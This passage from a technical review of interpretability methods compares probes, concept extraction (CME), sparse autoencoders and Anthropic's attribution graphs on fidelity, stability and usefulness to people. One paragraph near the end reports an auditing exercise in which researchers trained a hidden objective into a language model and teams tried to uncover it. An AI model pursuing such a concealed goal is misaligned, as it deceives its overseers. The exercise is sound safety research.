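A classifier trained on a network's activity, often called a probe, may find a concept that has no effect on the network's output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. Grass may account for much of the network's activity without contributing to the label, so a probe for grass would be accurate even though grass does not explain the label. Measures of importance are meant to detect this, and they do in a simple case, since the gradient in the direction of grass is 0 if the output does not depend on grass. Reports that give only a probe's accuracy do not rule out the possibility that the concept has no effect on the output.

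Dimanov's thesis reports an average F1 of 86% for CME, which is a figure of this kind. CME, described in *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020), trains a probe for every concept on each layer's activity, using a limited number of images with concept labels. For each concept, it keeps the layer that predicts that concept best. It then trains a readable model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, to predict the network's output from the concepts. This model shows how concepts lead to a label, which a list of importance scores cannot do.

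On simple drawings of shapes, CME worked almost perfectly. One network had to identify every combination of shape and size, so it needed only these two concepts. From 100 labelled images, CME recovered both concepts accurately and irrelevant ones, such as position, poorly. The extracted model gave the same answer as the network for 99.3% of test images, compared with 38.3% for a model based on an earlier method, Net2Vec.

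The 86% comes from a harder task with photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The original network identified the species correctly 82.7% of the time. The table also includes a concept bottleneck model, a separate network trained to predict the concepts and then name the species from those predictions alone.

| Method | Average F1 for concepts | Agreement with the original network | Accuracy on species |
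|---|---|---|---|
| CME | 86.3% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Net2Vec | 85.9% | 73.8% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 92% | 77.5% | 75.7% |

The F1 score measures agreement with people's labels, and it is nearly the same for CME and Net2Vec. The relevant measure of fidelity is agreement with the network, and CME's extracted model gave a different answer from the network for about a quarter of the photographs. Even this measure reveals little about the network's inner workings, because two models that are both usually right about birds will usually agree. The bottleneck model, which was not built to imitate the network, agreed with it slightly more often than CME's model did.

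Averages can also hide how errors accumulate. If a network needs two concepts and a method gets each right 90% of the time, it may get at least one wrong in 20% of cases. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore counted the errors in each photograph and found that CME got at least four concepts wrong in 25% of the photographs.

A further difficulty is that the researchers used a cleaned version of the data, in which a majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concepts. Someone could therefore look up the original network's predicted species in a table and get all 112 concepts right whenever the network was right. At most 17.3% of photographs would have any errors. The table would recover the concepts better than CME did, but this would not be evidence that the network represents wing colour. An F1 of 86% is compatible with a network that uses the concepts and with one that recognises each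 species in some other way.

Kazhdan and colleagues interpret the low agreement as evidence that the bird network relies on information outside the 112 concepts, and they do not claim that the extracted model fully explains the network. Their interpretation is plausible, but errors in the probes or an overly simple final model could also lower the agreement.

The thesis's other framework, DGINN, extracts representations of particular classes from 5% of a network's parameters. That figure shows the representations are compact, but 5% of a network with 20 million parameters is still a million, far too many to read one by one. It also does not establish that the selected parameters are necessary, since removing them may change nothing if the network stores the same information elsewhere. To show that the 5% matter, a researcher would have to test the network with only those parameters and then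 without them, and compare both results with random selections of the same size. Even these tests would not explain what the parameters compute in terms a person understands.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic explanations need parts that a person can describe, but single units are often unsuitable. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that many units respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. Here a "feature" is a pattern inside the network, not an entry in the input.

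Two units can hold three features in this way if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, 0.87), d₃ = (−½, −0.87)

The first unit's activity is −½ for both the second and the third feature, so it cannot distinguish them on its own, but the two units together can. For example, activity of (½, 0.87) equals d₁ + d₂, so the first two features are present.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without knowing them in advance. It is a small network that turns a layer's activity a into a long list of non-negative numbers, z₁ to zₘ, and then rebuilds the activity as â = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. In a common version, training minimises

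‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second pushes most of the numbers to zero. Researchers or a language model then name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it most. People seem to find such features easier to interpret than single units, according to three experiments with 560 participants on image networks in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). They measured how clear the features looked to people, but did not test whether the features helped them predict what a network would do.

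The penalty can also produce features that the network does not have. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" in perpendicular directions, and all the triangles in the data are red. Describing a red triangle with two features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single feature halfway between them incurs only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a "red triangle" feature, even if the rest of the network uses colour and shape separately. This is entanglement again, caused by the training objective and the data instead of a user's examples.

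Several teams tested sparse autoencoders against simple alternatives in 2025. In a version of the randomisation test, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that they scored similarly on automatic measures of interpretability to autoencoders for trained models. A convincing label is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The result does not show that every feature of a trained model is meaningless, because even a random network passes on information about the words in its input, and some features may simply detect those words. Guided Backprop's defenders made a similar point about pictures of single objects.

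Other researchers tested whether the features were useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used them to build probes on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few or mislabelled examples, where good features should help most. These probes did better than ordinary ones on some datasets, but not consistently. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting concepts in language models and for steering the models' output towards a concept. Sparse autoencoders detected concepts less well than a simpler method, which subtracts the average activity without a concept from the average activity with it. They also steered the models less well than written instructions did.

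These results count against sparse autoencoders for finding concepts the user can already name. Both teams supplied labelled examples, so the tests are weaker evidence about finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which is the main reason to train an autoencoder without labels. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tried another way to find a network's natural parts, looking for directions that affect later layers and interact with few others. The method succeeded on small networks for modular arithmetic and image classification, but on two small language models the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no more interpretable than those from PCA.

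### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how a network uses them. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method meant to show how features combine to produce a language model's next word. The method replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each word position separately, with a network of sparse features trained to imitate them. Anthropic calls the result a replacement model.

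The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the features active at each word, the input words, the possible output words and error terms. Each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.25 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the edge between them is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. They remove the least influential nodes and edges, then group similar features to make the graph readable.

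In one of the papers' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The graph is much more informative than scores for the words of the prompt, which could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered but not that the model used an intermediate step.

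The edges in the attribution graph are themselves attributions. They add up exactly because the researchers hold fixed the two non-linear operations that would otherwise prevent it: the attention patterns, which determine how much information each word receives from the others, and the normalisation of activity. *The Local Interaction Basis* also uses Integrated Gradients to calculate the links in its graph.

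Researchers can test a graph by intervening in the original model. When Anthropic's team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A heat map of the prompt's words provides no comparable prediction about the model's internals. For image classifiers, *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024) similarly blocks or weakens internal components to find which ones significantly affect the prediction.

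A successful intervention supports only one link, and only at the strength tested. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues changed individual units and found substantial non-linear effects that differed from one unit to another. The effect of doubling a unit's activity may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of switching it off. Earlier work on steering had mostly assumed that effects add up along a fixed direction.

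Anthropic's researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure does not estimate how often the method would work for an outside auditor. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

The replacement model omits several things:

- It does not explain attention. The graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it, which may be the most important step in some answers.
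- It does not reproduce the model exactly. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original in about half of cases. For a single prompt, the researchers add error terms that restore the original output, but an error term has no interpretation.
- It shows only active features. If a model answers because a feature that normally makes it decline is off, the graph may miss the reason.
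- It may reach the right output by different steps, as the second zebra network did.

Interventions on the original model can sometimes reveal that a replacement model contains parts the original lacks, because those parts won't have the predicted effect. Interventions can't fill in the parts that the graph omits.

### Comparing the three families

Concept-based and mechanistic explanations are not clearly more stable than attributions. Attributions change with the baseline and the background data, and CAVs change with the examples and the layer. When Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different samples of images, K-means and NMF returned fairly similar concepts each time, but PCA did not. The features found by sparse autoencoders depend even on the random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same language-model data, changing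 only the seed, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but the features from one run can't be treated as the definitive set of parts that make up the network.

Concept-based explanations have the strongest evidence of being useful to people, though that evidence is thin. *CRAFT* (2023) extracts concepts with NMF and can show where each one appears in an image. It significantly improved people's performance in only two of the three scenarios that Colin and colleagues had used to test heat maps, the same number as the best attribution methods.

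More meaningful explanations can even do harm. Nicolson's doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, reports a study in which sonographers estimated fetal age with help from a model that compares each scan with typical examples. Explanations could reduce both their trust in the model and their performance if its reasoning did not match their own. Trusting the model less may be appropriate if it reasons badly, but performing worse is still a harm.

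Most of the evidence on mechanistic explanations comes from specialists. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams look for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and some of them used sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. The exercise shows that such access can help, but the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so it does not isolate what the autoencoders contributed.

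| | Feature attribution | Concept-based | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | Low for pixels, higher for familiar measurements | High if the concept's name is right | High, and includes intermediate steps; many parts have no name |
| Fidelity | Varies by method; completeness fixes only the total | Exact for the rebuilt activity in the last layer; no such guarantee earlier | Interventions support some links; attention and errors remain unexplained |
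| Stability | Depends on the baseline, data and method | Depends on the examples, layer and extraction method | About 30% of features shared between seeds in one test; stability of whole graphs not established |
| Use to people | Helps with some tasks, not others | Helped in two of three scenarios; people's reading of TCAV scores untested by Kim and colleagues | One exercise with specialists; benefit to lay people not established |

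None of these studies compared how well people predicted the same model's output when given a heat map, a list of concepts or an attribution graph. Such a comparison could also include a group that received no explanation and instead ran the model on inputs of its choice.
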